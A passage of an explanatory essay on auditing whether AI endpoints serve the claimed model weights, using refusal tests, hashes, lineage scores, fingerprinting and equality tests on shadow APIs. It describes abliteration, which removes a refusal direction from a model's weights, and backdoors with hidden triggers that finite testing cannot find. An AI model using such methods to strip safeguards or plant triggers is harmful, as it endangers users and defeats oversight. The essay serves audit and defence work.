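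The auditor also has to test at the right time. A weekly check, timed without knowledge of the attack, would have had a 32% chance of falling within the 53 hours. With daily checks, at least two would have fallen within them.

### When only some requests reach the altered copy

Now suppose that the endpoint sends one request in ten to the altered copy. The probability that it answers a harmful prompt is

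$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.117$$

The three-prompt test would almost always miss this, because all three prompts get answers only about 0.16% of the time. With 30 prompts the auditor should expect about 3.5 answers, compared with 0.6 from an honest endpoint. The two ranges overlap, so the auditor has to choose a threshold:

| Prompts sent | Flag the endpoint if it answers | Honest endpoints flagged | Endpoints diverting a tenth of requests flagged |
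|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 or more | 2.2% | 70% |
| 100 | 7 or more | 0.4% | 96% |

The refusal test does much better than general-purpose tests. The recalibrated rank-based test and MMD both missed a diversion of this size, even with 200 requests. The refusal test needs fewer prompts because it uses only those on which the two models nearly always differ.

These error rates assume that the endpoint chooses a model separately for each request. Since some endpoints keep each user on one server, the prompts should come from several accounts and sessions.

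### Choosing prompts for the property at stake

How well a test prompt can tell the two models apart depends on the ratio of their probabilities of giving the same response. The altered copy answers a JailbreakBench prompt with probability 0.99 and the original with probability 0.02, so the altered copy is about 50 times as likely to answer. Multiplying the ratios for three answers gives about 120,000. The two models are about equally likely to answer a GPQA question correctly, so the ratio for a correct answer is about 1. Multiplying a thousand such ratios still gives about 1, so a larger benchmark would not have helped.

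The auditor should therefore start from what the customer relies on, because prompts that test one use cannot replace prompts that test another. If a company uses a model's refusals to protect the public, the auditor should send requests that the model ought to refuse. If the company uses the model to write software, the auditor should set coding tasks and check whether the code is secure as well as whether it runs.

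Some faults appear only when a prompt combines two subjects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote code as good as that of other leading models, but wrote less secure code when the request contained certain politically sensitive words that were irrelevant to the task. An auditor who tested coding and politics separately would have missed this. An equality test would have missed it too, because the fault was in DeepSeek's own model and would appear in both a genuine endpoint and a genuine reference model. To find such faults, an auditor has to compare the model's output with a standard for good code instead of with the output of another copy.

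A failed refusal test does not prove that someone has replaced the weights, because a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules can have a similar effect. In the Prime Intellect case the configuration had not changed, but a customer had no way to know that. Three answers to harmful prompts would have been a good reason to stop using the endpoint at once, but not enough to establish what had gone wrong.

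### What a weight check would have found

A hash check would have found the difference if the auditor had hashed the files that were running. DeepSeek publishes the official weights on Hugging Face, and abliteration changes some of the stored numbers, so at least some files would no longer match. But an auditor who had inspected Prime Intellect's files on 7 November would have found a match. Two days later, an intruder with administrative access could perhaps have shown the auditor the original files while serving the altered ones. Attestation of the loaded weights is designed to verify which weights are being served, provided that customers check it on every connection.

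A lineage score would probably still have shown that the altered copy was related to the original. Prime Intellect reports no comparison of the weights, so this is an inference from the scores of fine-tuned models. Thakur and Khoury scored the chat version of Llama-2-7B at 0.995 against its base model, even though chat training usually changes a model's behaviour far more than abliteration does.

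The arithmetic of abliteration supports the inference. In a common version of the technique, the modifier finds a direction $r$ in the model's activations that distinguishes requests it refuses from requests it answers. The modifier then removes that direction from whatever each layer adds to the activations. If $r$ has length 1, the new output matrix and branch product are

$$W_{out}' = (I - rr^{\top})\,W_{out}, \qquad M' = (I - rr^{\top})\,M$$

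and the cosine between the old and new branch products is

$$\cos(M, M') = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\lVert r^{\top}M\rVert^2}{\lVert M\rVert^2}}$$

The fraction is the share of $M$'s squared entries that lies along $r$. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, an average direction holds 1/4,096 of the total, which gives a cosine of 0.9999. Even if the refusal direction held 100 times the average share, the cosine would be 0.988. Subtracting the identity part, as the lineage score does, should barely change these figures.

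This is less certain for V4.1 Flash because Prime Intellect does not identify the method used to make the altered copy, and Thakur and Khoury did not test their score on mixture-of-experts models such as V4.1 Flash.

The magnitude-based weight scores that Chen and colleagues compared also stayed close to 1 for models with a shared base, regardless of how developers had post-trained them.

In *AWM*, Zeng et al. (2026) designed a weight fingerprint to withstand six kinds of change made after training, and it correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), the similarity score of repeatedly fine-tuned image classifiers fell with every round of fine-tuning, but shared ancestry was still detectable after several rounds.

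"Related" would have been the right answer, since the altered copy descends from DeepSeek's model, but it would not have been an assurance that the copy still refuses dangerous requests.

### What a finite test cannot exclude

The refusal test works because the altered copy misbehaves on almost every harmful prompt. A fault that appears on few inputs is much harder to find. If a share $q$ of requests triggers it, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen test prompts all miss it is

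$$(1-q)^n$$

The auditor needs about $3/q$ prompts to bring the chance of missing a fault that affects a fraction $q$ of requests below 5%. After 10,000 prompts without a fault, the auditor cannot rule out with 95% confidence a fault that affects 3 requests in 10,000. On an endpoint with a million requests a day, that would be 300 faulty answers a day.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real traffic. Someone who plants a fault can tie it to an input that nobody else would send. Such a fault is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is its trigger. If the trigger is five words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there are $10^{20}$ possibilities. An auditor who tried a billion of them would have about one chance in 100 billion of finding the trigger.

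*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on a sample of applications and finds nothing wrong. But the company has planted a backdoor that guarantees approval when an applicant's details are changed slightly in a particular way, such as in the last digits of the loan amount. The company can then sell these changes to applicants.

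### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor unless it has the secret key. The key lets the backdoor's owner alter any input slightly so that the model's output changes. By the usual standard in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

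They prove this for two kinds of observer. The first can only send inputs to the models and see the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, anyone can turn any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) into a backdoored version, and this observer cannot find a single input on which it differs from the original. An auditor comparing an endpoint with a reference model is in this position, so no feasible number of test inputs would reveal the backdoor.

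The other observer has the model's complete description, including its weights and training data. For this observer, the proofs cover only simple models. One proof is for the Random Fourier Features method and assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard to solve, which follows from standard assumptions about lattices. The other is for networks with a single hidden layer and assumes that Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data, is hard. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

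Neither result covers a modern language model trained in the usual way and examined by someone who has its weights. Both concern what is possible in principle and are not evidence that any deployed model contains such a backdoor.

Adding a backdoor to a published model changes its files, so a hash check can detect the change even when an observer without the weights cannot detect the backdoor. The check does not help if the developer planted the backdoor before release, because the published hashes then belong to the backdoored weights. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

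Later work has clarified which backdoors can stay hidden. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only by labelling which training inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. Kaneko shows that if training on these examples produces a model that responds to the right triggers, then training has learned the rule that defines a trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule with the same accuracy. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

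Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With an easily learned rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result offers an auditor limited reassurance because the defender needs both the weights and a representative set of labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not provide the triggers. These usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after something has gone wrong. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule and gives no method for discovering that a backdoor exists.

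The 2022 constructions fall outside it because they do not rely on labels. So does 2025 work by Christiano and colleagues. By Kaneko's account, they obtain backdoors that no defence can stop when the attacker chooses the model's function directly. Kaneko also cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on removing a backdoor without first detecting it. Removal may be the more practical aim if detection is sometimes impossible.

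### When a different set of weights is harmless

There is a reasonable case for ignoring weight differences that have no relevant effect on behaviour. Customers pay for answers, and requiring every file to match its published hash would fail many honest hosts. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, offers several of the October version of V4.1 Flash. In its guide to running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Unsloth describes the 508-gigabyte copy as "lossless". Even if it is, a copy in a new format will fail a hash check, just as the abliterated one would.

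The case for treating two models as the same is strongest when the auditor can show from the weights that they compute the same function. If one is a lossless copy, the auditor can decode both files and compare the numbers. If its hidden units were reordered, the auditor can restore the original order and then compare. Neither check uses test prompts, so the result holds for every input.

Most differences in the weights slightly change what the model computes, and testing is then needed to tell whether the change matters. Unsloth reports that its smallest highlighted copy, at 250 gigabytes, gives the same most likely token as the original 88.2% of the time. An auditor cannot tell from that figure alone whether the other 11.8% are harmless synonyms or include the first words of a refusal. The auditor has to test the properties the customer relies on, in the configuration the customer will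 use.

The value of a behavioural test also depends on who changed the weights and how. Rounding errors from a known quantisation tool are not deliberate, so behaviour on a broad sample of prompts is a fair guide to behaviour on other prompts. The same clean result is much weaker evidence if the weights came from an unknown person who could have hidden a trigger in them. Similar behaviour is also not enough if a provider has promised a particular file or a researcher needs to repeat an experiment exactly, because the weights themselves must then match.

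Which differences are relevant depends on the customer. Gizmodo reports that Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, openly sells models it advertises as AI that "doesn't say no", including one built on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Its customers want a model that doesn't refuse requests, while Prime Intellect's customers got that change without asking for it.

Someone who used Prime Intellect's endpoint only for science questions during those 53 hours probably got answers as good as usual. But an intruder was choosing the model, and could have replaced it again at any time with one that got the science wrong.

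## Deciding which result to trust: a worked audit

When two tests of an endpoint disagree, the auditor has to decide how much to trust each result. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that is a good example, because its tests disagreed in several ways and nobody outside the services could inspect the weights.

### Three services and 24 endpoints

The audit covers "shadow APIs", services that resell a company's models under their original names. The seller uses its own accounts and doesn't publish where it sends the requests. People use shadow APIs because they can be cheaper than the official service and work in countries the company doesn't serve.

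Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two 2024 conferences that had public code. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 called a shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, found more papers and services, and repeated the search until it turned up nothing new. They ended with 17 services used in 187 papers, and peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

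Between September and December 2025 they tested three of the services, which they call A, E and H. They chose these for their popularity, public access and range of models. They tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, and used the developers' own endpoints as the reference.

Their identity test was LLMmap, which recognises a model from its answers to a few chosen questions. They extended its database to 60 models. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, to a model other than the advertised one:

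| Advertised model | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B (Zhipu AI) | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B (Google) | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |

Some of these 11 cases are weaker evidence of substitution than others. In seven, the closest match came from the same developer as the advertised model, and LLMmap tends to confuse closely related models. Substitution would also make little business sense in some of the seven. H charged $0.27 per million input tokens for GPT-5-mini, while OpenAI charged $1.25 for GPT-5, so H would have lost money by serving GPT-5 instead unless it had a much cheaper source.

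The DeepSeek-Reasoner matches may not involve different weights. Services A and E list DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat as one model, V3.2, with thinking mode on or off. An endpoint that ran the right weights with thinking off would therefore look like DeepSeek-Chat. Customers would still get a much worse service. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, A's DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 39 percentage points below the official endpoint.

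The matches to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, are weak evidence that A and E were serving it in place of GPT-5. LLMmap returns the nearest model in its database even when none is close. Official GPT-5 was at a distance of 13.1 from its own entry, while the endpoints at A and E were 20.9 and 23.5 from GLM-4-9B. Their AIME scores were only 2 to 8 points below official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the claimed model on standard tests, but a mistaken match seems more likely here, because a model with 9 billion weights could hardly come that close to GPT-5 on AIME.

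The evidence is much stronger for H's GPT-4o-mini. Its distance from Qwen2.5-7B's entry was 17.4, less than official GPT-4o-mini's distance from its own entry (20.0). Zhang and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5-7B separately. It scored 42.9% on the science benchmark GPQA, compared with 44.6% for official GPT-4o-mini, and 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4%. A customer who checked H's endpoint with GPQA alone would probably have noticed nothing, but its AIME score was much lower than the official model's. However, the AIME scores represent only 3 and 13 correct answers out of 90, from three runs of 30 problems.

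### The right fingerprint with the wrong answers

LLMmap identified the model on all three services as Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the model's accuracy fell from 83.82% at Google's endpoint to about 37% on each service. On a legal reasoning test, it fell by 40 to 43 points. A customer who relied on the fingerprint would have accepted a service that was dangerous to use for medical questions.

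Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its thinking disabled or cut short to save money. This is possible, but probably not the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without a thinking step, scored 73% on the same questions through its official endpoint.

The three services' scores were also almost equally low, between 36.6% and 37.3%, which points to a common cause. The services may have bought access from the same supplier, or the audit itself may have caused the low scores. Its settings fix the random seed for the three services' Gemini models but not for Google's endpoint, so the requests were not quite identical. Reading the raw answers would show whether the model chose the wrong option or the service cut it off before it finished.

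### Where the two identity tests disagreed

Zhang and colleagues also applied Model Equality Testing, which checks whether an endpoint's answers follow the same distribution as the reference model's. They ran it on all 24 endpoints with AIME prompts and again with GPQA prompts. Their results, sorted by what LLMmap found, are:

| LLMmap's closest match | Equality rejected on both | Rejected on one | Rejected on neither |
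|---|---|---|---|
| Another model (11 endpoints) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| The advertised model (13 endpoints) | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The two tests agree fairly well, but six endpoints that LLMmap recognised as the advertised model failed an equality test at least once. Both results can be correct, because a new system prompt or thinking setting can make an endpoint fail the equality test while LLMmap still recognises the model.

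The result also depended on the prompts. E's Gemini-2.5-flash passed on AIME and GPQA but failed on two sets of harmful requests, while E's DeepSeek-Chat did the reverse. Testing with only one kind of prompt would have cleared one of these endpoints and flagged the other.

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results carefully. They say that a difference in behaviour doesn't identify its cause, and that a fingerprint match supports a claim about the model behind an endpoint without proving it. They use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the advertised name and the evidence, without implying an intention to deceive. They don't extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test or treat a pass as proof of authenticity. They are less careful in their recommendations, where they write that "model substitution is widespread among the audited endpoints".

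### From error rates to a probability

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of LLMmap and Model Equality Testing on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases without a substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

These rates don't directly give the probability that a flagged endpoint is running a substitute. That also depends on the prior, the auditor's estimate before testing. Suppose 5% of endpoints of this kind run a substitute. After an LLMmap flag, the probability is

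$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.03} = 0.625$$

The false positive rate is only 3%, but more than a third of flagged endpoints are honest because honest endpoints far outnumber dishonest ones.

If the two tests make their errors independently, the auditor can multiply their rates. Out of 10,000 endpoints, 500 of them running a substitute, the results would be:

| LLMmap | Equality test | Substituted | Honest | Probability of substitution |
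|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 386 | 13 | 97% |
| Flag | Pass | 89 | 272 | 25% |
| Pass | Flag | 20 | 430 | 4.5% |
| Pass | Pass | 5 | 8,785 | 0.05% |

What the auditor should do with these probabilities depends on the cost of each mistake. If acting against an honest provider costs $c$ and failing to act against a dishonest one costs $b$, acting is worthwhile when the probability of substitution is above

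$$\frac{c}{c+b}$$

A researcher choosing where to run an experiment loses little by leaving an honest endpoint, but using a substituted one could ruin the work. If the second mistake is ten times as bad, the threshold for leaving is 1/11, or 9%, and an LLMmap flag is reason enough to leave even if the endpoint passes the equality test. A false public accusation may do 50 times as much harm as a missed one. The threshold for accusing is then 50/51, or 98%, and even two flags fall just short of it.

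Zhang and colleagues recommend avoiding an endpoint if it fails any of four checks: LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, the stability of its benchmark scores and response times, and the operator's legal registration. This is sensible advice for a researcher who has other options, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether to accuse a provider, because each extra check gives an honest provider another chance to fail.

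### How common is substitution?

The 5% prior is an assumption, and the audit's results don't fit it. With that prior and the measured error rates, LLMmap should have flagged about two of the 24 endpoints, but it flagged 11. Either far more than 5% of these services substitute models, or LLMmap makes far more mistakes on live endpoints than it did in the controlled test.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Fang and colleagues, using their own test of factual recall, flagged 12 of 42 endpoints across 11 reselling platforms. Ten of the 12 claimed to serve Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey, so replacing them would save the most money. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited 20 resellers in November 2026 and found behavioural differences at seven of the ten that undercut official prices, and at two of the ten that didn't.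 The sample was not random, and the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07).

When Fang and colleagues retested 16 genuine endpoints against themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged five, a false positive rate of 31%. At that rate, a flag raises a 5% prior probability that an endpoint is not genuine to only 14%.

The prior matters most when the tests disagree. If an auditor has reason to think that 30% of a certain kind of reseller substitute models, an LLMmap flag with an equality pass puts the probability of substitution at 73% instead of 25%. An auditor should therefore state the prior and show how the answer changes with it. The evidence for basing the prior on price is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, and claim that this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful. But with only 24 endpoints,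 the result is too uncertain to refute it.

### When one cause sets off both tests

The 97% in the table assumes that the two tests raise false alarms independently, so that only 0.14% of honest endpoints (3% × 4.67%) would trigger both. That figure is probably far too low, because both tests examine text, and a hidden system prompt that changes the text could trigger both.

Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap and Model Equality Testing on honest endpoints in 30 settings, which differed in role prompt, temperature and use of retrieved documents. LLMmap flagged 19 of the settings and Model Equality Testing flagged 29. The paper doesn't report how many settings both tests flagged, but from these totals it must be at least 18.

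Suppose one in ten honest providers adds a system prompt of this kind, and both tests flag 60% of those providers. The share of honest endpoints with two flags rises from 0.14% to about 6%, and the probability of substitution after two flags falls from 97% to 40%.

Fang and colleagues have an interest in this comparison, because it favours their own test, which had no false positives in the same settings. The 29 rejections are also false only as evidence of a different model, since Model Equality Testing is supposed to detect any change in the distribution of answers. But *AgentProv* found much the same problem with five models run under added system prompts. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected 67% of the honest cases and the rank-based test 53%, compared with 7% for *AgentProv*'s own method, which is based on which software tool a model chooses.

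Missed substitutions can have a common cause too. A student model trained to imitate the original closely could pass both tests.

A second test is most useful when it can fail for different reasons from the first. After an LLMmap flag, an auditor learns more from testing tool choices or counting input tokens than from another comparison of ordinary text. Adding up flags can therefore mislead. Zhang and colleagues rate an endpoint "high risk" if it has at least three of four flags (fingerprint, equality, performance and response times), but a single faulty setting could produce several of them.

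### An audit procedure

The auditor should first write down which version of which model the provider claims to serve, and whether the provider is promising the exact file, descent from a named model, a served configuration or a distribution of answers. The auditor should also choose the reference, the tolerance and the false positive rate before seeing any answers. These choices, along with the smallest share of diverted traffic that matters, determine how many requests to send. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that many methods fix this number in advance, so an auditor can't tell whether a given diversion is detectable.

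Next, the auditor should get the strongest evidence that their access allows. Attestation of the loaded weights is the best available if it covers the connection that carries the answers. With the weights but no attestation, the auditor can hash the files and recompute some answers. If the auditor has only an endpoint but the provider returns token log probabilities, comparing these with log probabilities from a trusted deployment is better than comparing text. An auditor who has only text can still find differences, but should expect to be unable to explain some of them.

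Before suspecting the weights, the auditor should run controls for the serving stack. One control is to test the official endpoint against itself, which measures the false positive rate under the conditions of the audit. Another is to compare the input token counts each endpoint reports for the same request. For one question, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's own endpoint reported 36 input tokens and two resellers reported 4,416. Nearly all the extra tokens were cached, as they would be if the resellers added a long system prompt to every request. Altered billing could produce the same count, so the extra tokens suggest an added prompt but don't prove there was one.

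Counting refusals separately from wrong answers also helps. One reseller's Claude Opus 5 declined 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official endpoint declined one. When Wu and colleagues left refusals out, the difference in accuracy disappeared, which suggests a change in instructions or filtering more than a weaker model. In their own pilot, removing an instruction about refusing coincided with a rise in Opus's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. An auditor who saw only the lower score might easily have concluded that the weights were different.

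The test prompts should measure what the customer depends on, and the auditor should check that the prompts can expose the likely substitutes. For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They then simulated diverting some requests to a cheaper model by mixing the two models' saved answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Opus 5 in a tenth of requests, the test detected the switch 94% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna replaced the more expensive GPT-6 Astra in a quarter of requests, the test detected it only 4% of the time. Both figures are probably optimistic, because Wu and colleagues calculated them from the same answers they had used to choose the questions.

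If the answers differ from the reference model's, the auditor can then ask which model might be producing them and for what share of requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) follows this order. An auditor who started by asking which model it is would get a name even for an honest endpoint, as happens with LLMmap's nearest match.

The auditor then has to repeat the test. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes were probably noise around the threshold, but one reseller's GPT-6 Astra went from slightly above the official accuracy to 25 points below it. Asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered that the prize had not been awarded yet and sometimes answered correctly, which would fit a reseller sending part of its traffic to an older model.

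Each round needs fresh answers from the reference, because official models change too. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the rate at which GLM-5 disagreed with its own earlier answers rose from 4.2% to 16.5% over six months. An auditor using the old answers could have accused an honest reseller of a change that the developer had made.

### Writing the report

The four categories from *Salmonella* typing work for models if the auditor applies them to the claim being tested:

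| Category | Meaning in a model audit |
|---|---|
| Full | The evidence agrees with the claim, within the stated tolerance |
| Inconclusive | The evidence fits several explanations or covers only part of the claim |
| Incongruent | There is separate evidence that the right weights are running, but the behaviour differs |
| Incorrect | There is separate evidence that other weights are running |

The last two categories need evidence beyond a difference in the answers, such as attestation, server logs or an inspection of the files. Without it, the auditor should report "inconclusive" and add the most likely explanation. Some of the shadow API results would then read:

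| Endpoint | Main evidence | Category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini on E | Recognised as itself; passed both equality tests | Full, for behaviour on those prompts |
| Gemini-2.5-flash on A, E and H | Recognised as itself; failed on medicine and law | Inconclusive, probably incongruent |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner on A and H | Matched to DeepSeek-Chat; failed both equality tests | Inconclusive, probably incongruent |
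| GPT-5 on A and E | Matched to GLM-4-9B; nearly normal on AIME | Inconclusive |
| GPT-4o-mini on H | Matched closely to Qwen2.5-7B; failed both equality tests; collapsed on AIME | Inconclusive, probably incorrect |

This list is more useful to a customer than "46% failed", because the customer can tell from each row what to check next. H could answer the suspicion about GPT-4o-mini by showing records from its supplier. For Gemini-2.5-flash, a few requests with different thinking settings and output limits might be enough to find the fault.

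A model audit needs the same record of methods, versions and limitations that Yachison and colleagues ask for in serotyping. The report should give the endpoint's address, the model name in the request, the dates, the prompts or a way to obtain them, all the settings, and the source of the reference answers. It should also give the test's error rates and describe the endpoints used to measure them. A 3% false positive rate measured on honest endpoints with no added system prompt is weak evidence of the rate for a reseller that adds one. Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the raw responses as well, so that others can re-examine them when better tests exist.

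### Which evidence should govern

In a dispute over whether one company built its model from another's, weight evidence should take priority over behavioural tests. Lineage scores and training checkpoints bear directly on descent, whereas similar answers can come from distillation or shared training data. But the accused company usually holds the only copy of its weights, so if no other evidence counts, it can win by refusing access. Behavioural evidence should therefore be enough to justify an inspection by a neutral party, but not a verdict. Weight evidence also can't settle a complaint that a company trained its model on another model's answers.

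**Safety assurance** should rest on the behaviour of the served system, tested on the relevant hazards and in the configuration that people will use. The altered model in the Prime Intellect incident would probably have passed a test of descent while answering almost every harmful request. Behavioural tests can also mislead if they are run on the wrong endpoint. Zhang and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.90 for official Gemini-2.5-flash under one jailbreak attack, but about 0.67 on the three shadow APIs, so a safety researcher who used a shadow API would have underestimated the danger of Google's model.

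No finite test can rule out a hidden trigger, while a matching hash at least shows that nobody has altered the model since its developer released it. This is a strong objection to relying on behavioural tests when an attacker might have had access to the weights. A safety evaluator should then require both weights identical to the ones evaluated and a fresh test of the deployed system. If either check fails, the evaluator should withdraw the assurance, even if the other result is perfect.

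A researcher repeating an experiment should go by the exact weights and serving settings, because a small unrecorded difference could explain why the results don't match. If the model is open-weight, the researcher can publish the hashes, software versions and random seeds. If it is closed, the researcher can't hash the weights, and the best substitutes are a dated version name, access through the official endpoint and an archive of the raw answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a few identity checks every day or every few thousand requests, because a service can change models during an experiment.

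Checking a paper's original experiment requires knowing exactly which model it used. If the endpoint was serving Qwen2.5-7B under the name GPT-4o-mini, the paper's conclusions about GPT-4o-mini have no support, even if they hold for other models. Some researchers will find this requirement too strict, since a result that disappears when someone rounds the weights to 8 bits was perhaps never very interesting. Repeating the experiment on several similar models can also be a better test of a general claim, but it doesn't check what was done in the original experiment.

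The wording of the customer's contract should decide which result to trust, and most of the difficulty comes from contracts that promise only a model's name. *One Token Is Enough* reports that companies that pass requests on to many hosts acknowledge that those hosts use different levels of quantisation. A customer who needs 16-bit weights should therefore ask for them in writing. Passing a behavioural test won't later show that the weights are 16-bit. Fang and colleagues' test flagged none of nine quantised deployments, which is helpful when looking for substituted models but makes the test useless for enforcing a promise about precision.

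Wu and colleagues note that a difference from the official endpoint does not by itself show a breach, because the customer may have agreed to a fallback model or an added prompt. Some promises are much easier to check. Four of the resellers they tested returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, and one of those four also reported and charged for thousands of extra input tokens.

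For an ordinary customer, the most practical contract would specify the version, precision and permitted additions, and set a minimum score on a test of the customer's own work. The customer would use the test to judge whether the service was acceptable, and logs or attestation to check whether the provider had run the promised model. The provider may object that its scores vary for legitimate reasons, so the minimum should allow for the official endpoint's day-to-day variation. The customer should keep some of the test questions secret and change them regularly.
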